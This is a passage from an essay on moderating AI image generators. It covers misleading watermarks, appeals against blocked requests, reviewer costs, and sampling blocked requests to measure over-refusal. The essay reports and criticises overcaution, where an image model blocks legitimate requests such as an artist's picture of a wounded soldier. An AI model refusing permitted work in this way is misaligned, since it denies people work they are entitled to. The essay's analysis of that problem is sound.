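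Marks can also mislead. Someone who wanted to discredit the photograph of graves in Minab could ask a model to sharpen it slightly, then point to the AI watermark on the result. The photographer could answer by publishing the original file, if she still had it and it was safe to come forward. Laws that require labels, such as the EU's, don't solve this problem, because the mark would be accurate.

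Provenance data is still worth adding, because it costs honest users almost nothing and exposes careless deception.

### The case for appeals

Appeals are useful because first decisions are often wrong and the user may have evidence that the software lacked. Majumdar and colleagues' annotators judged that about 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled were safe. The researchers had selected posts evenly across nine labels, so this isn't Bluesky's overall error rate, but it suggests that a second review would often change the result.

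For an image model, most appeals would have to be quick. If the system blocked the comic artist's request for a picture of a wounded soldier, she could attach a few pages of her script and her brother's written consent, and a more capable model could reconsider the request with them. A person would review only the cases that remained unclear.

Human review of every appeal would become impractical as more people appealed. If one in a thousand of the 30 million people with wrongly blocked requests appealed, and each appeal took three minutes to review, the provider would need about 38 full-time reviewers. If one in ten appealed, it would need 3,750.

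Malicious users can appeal too, and consent forms are easy to forge, so an appeal could correct a misreading of a picture but shouldn't allow sexual edits of real people.

Appeals can't measure over-refusal, because most people will give up or reword the prompt instead of appealing. A provider could measure it by removing the names from a random sample of blocked requests and asking people to judge them. A thousand requests would be enough to tell whether roughly 2% or 18% of the blocks were correct. The provider already knows how many requests it blocks, so it could then estimate how many legitimate requests it turns away and publish that figure beside its results on forbidden pictures.

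People who appear in pictures also need a way to complain. An appeals process for refusals doesn't help when a model produces a forbidden picture, because nothing was refused and the person shown usually isn't the user. That person should be able to send the picture to the provider, which could check it for a watermark, try to trace the account that made it and stop further edits of their photograph.
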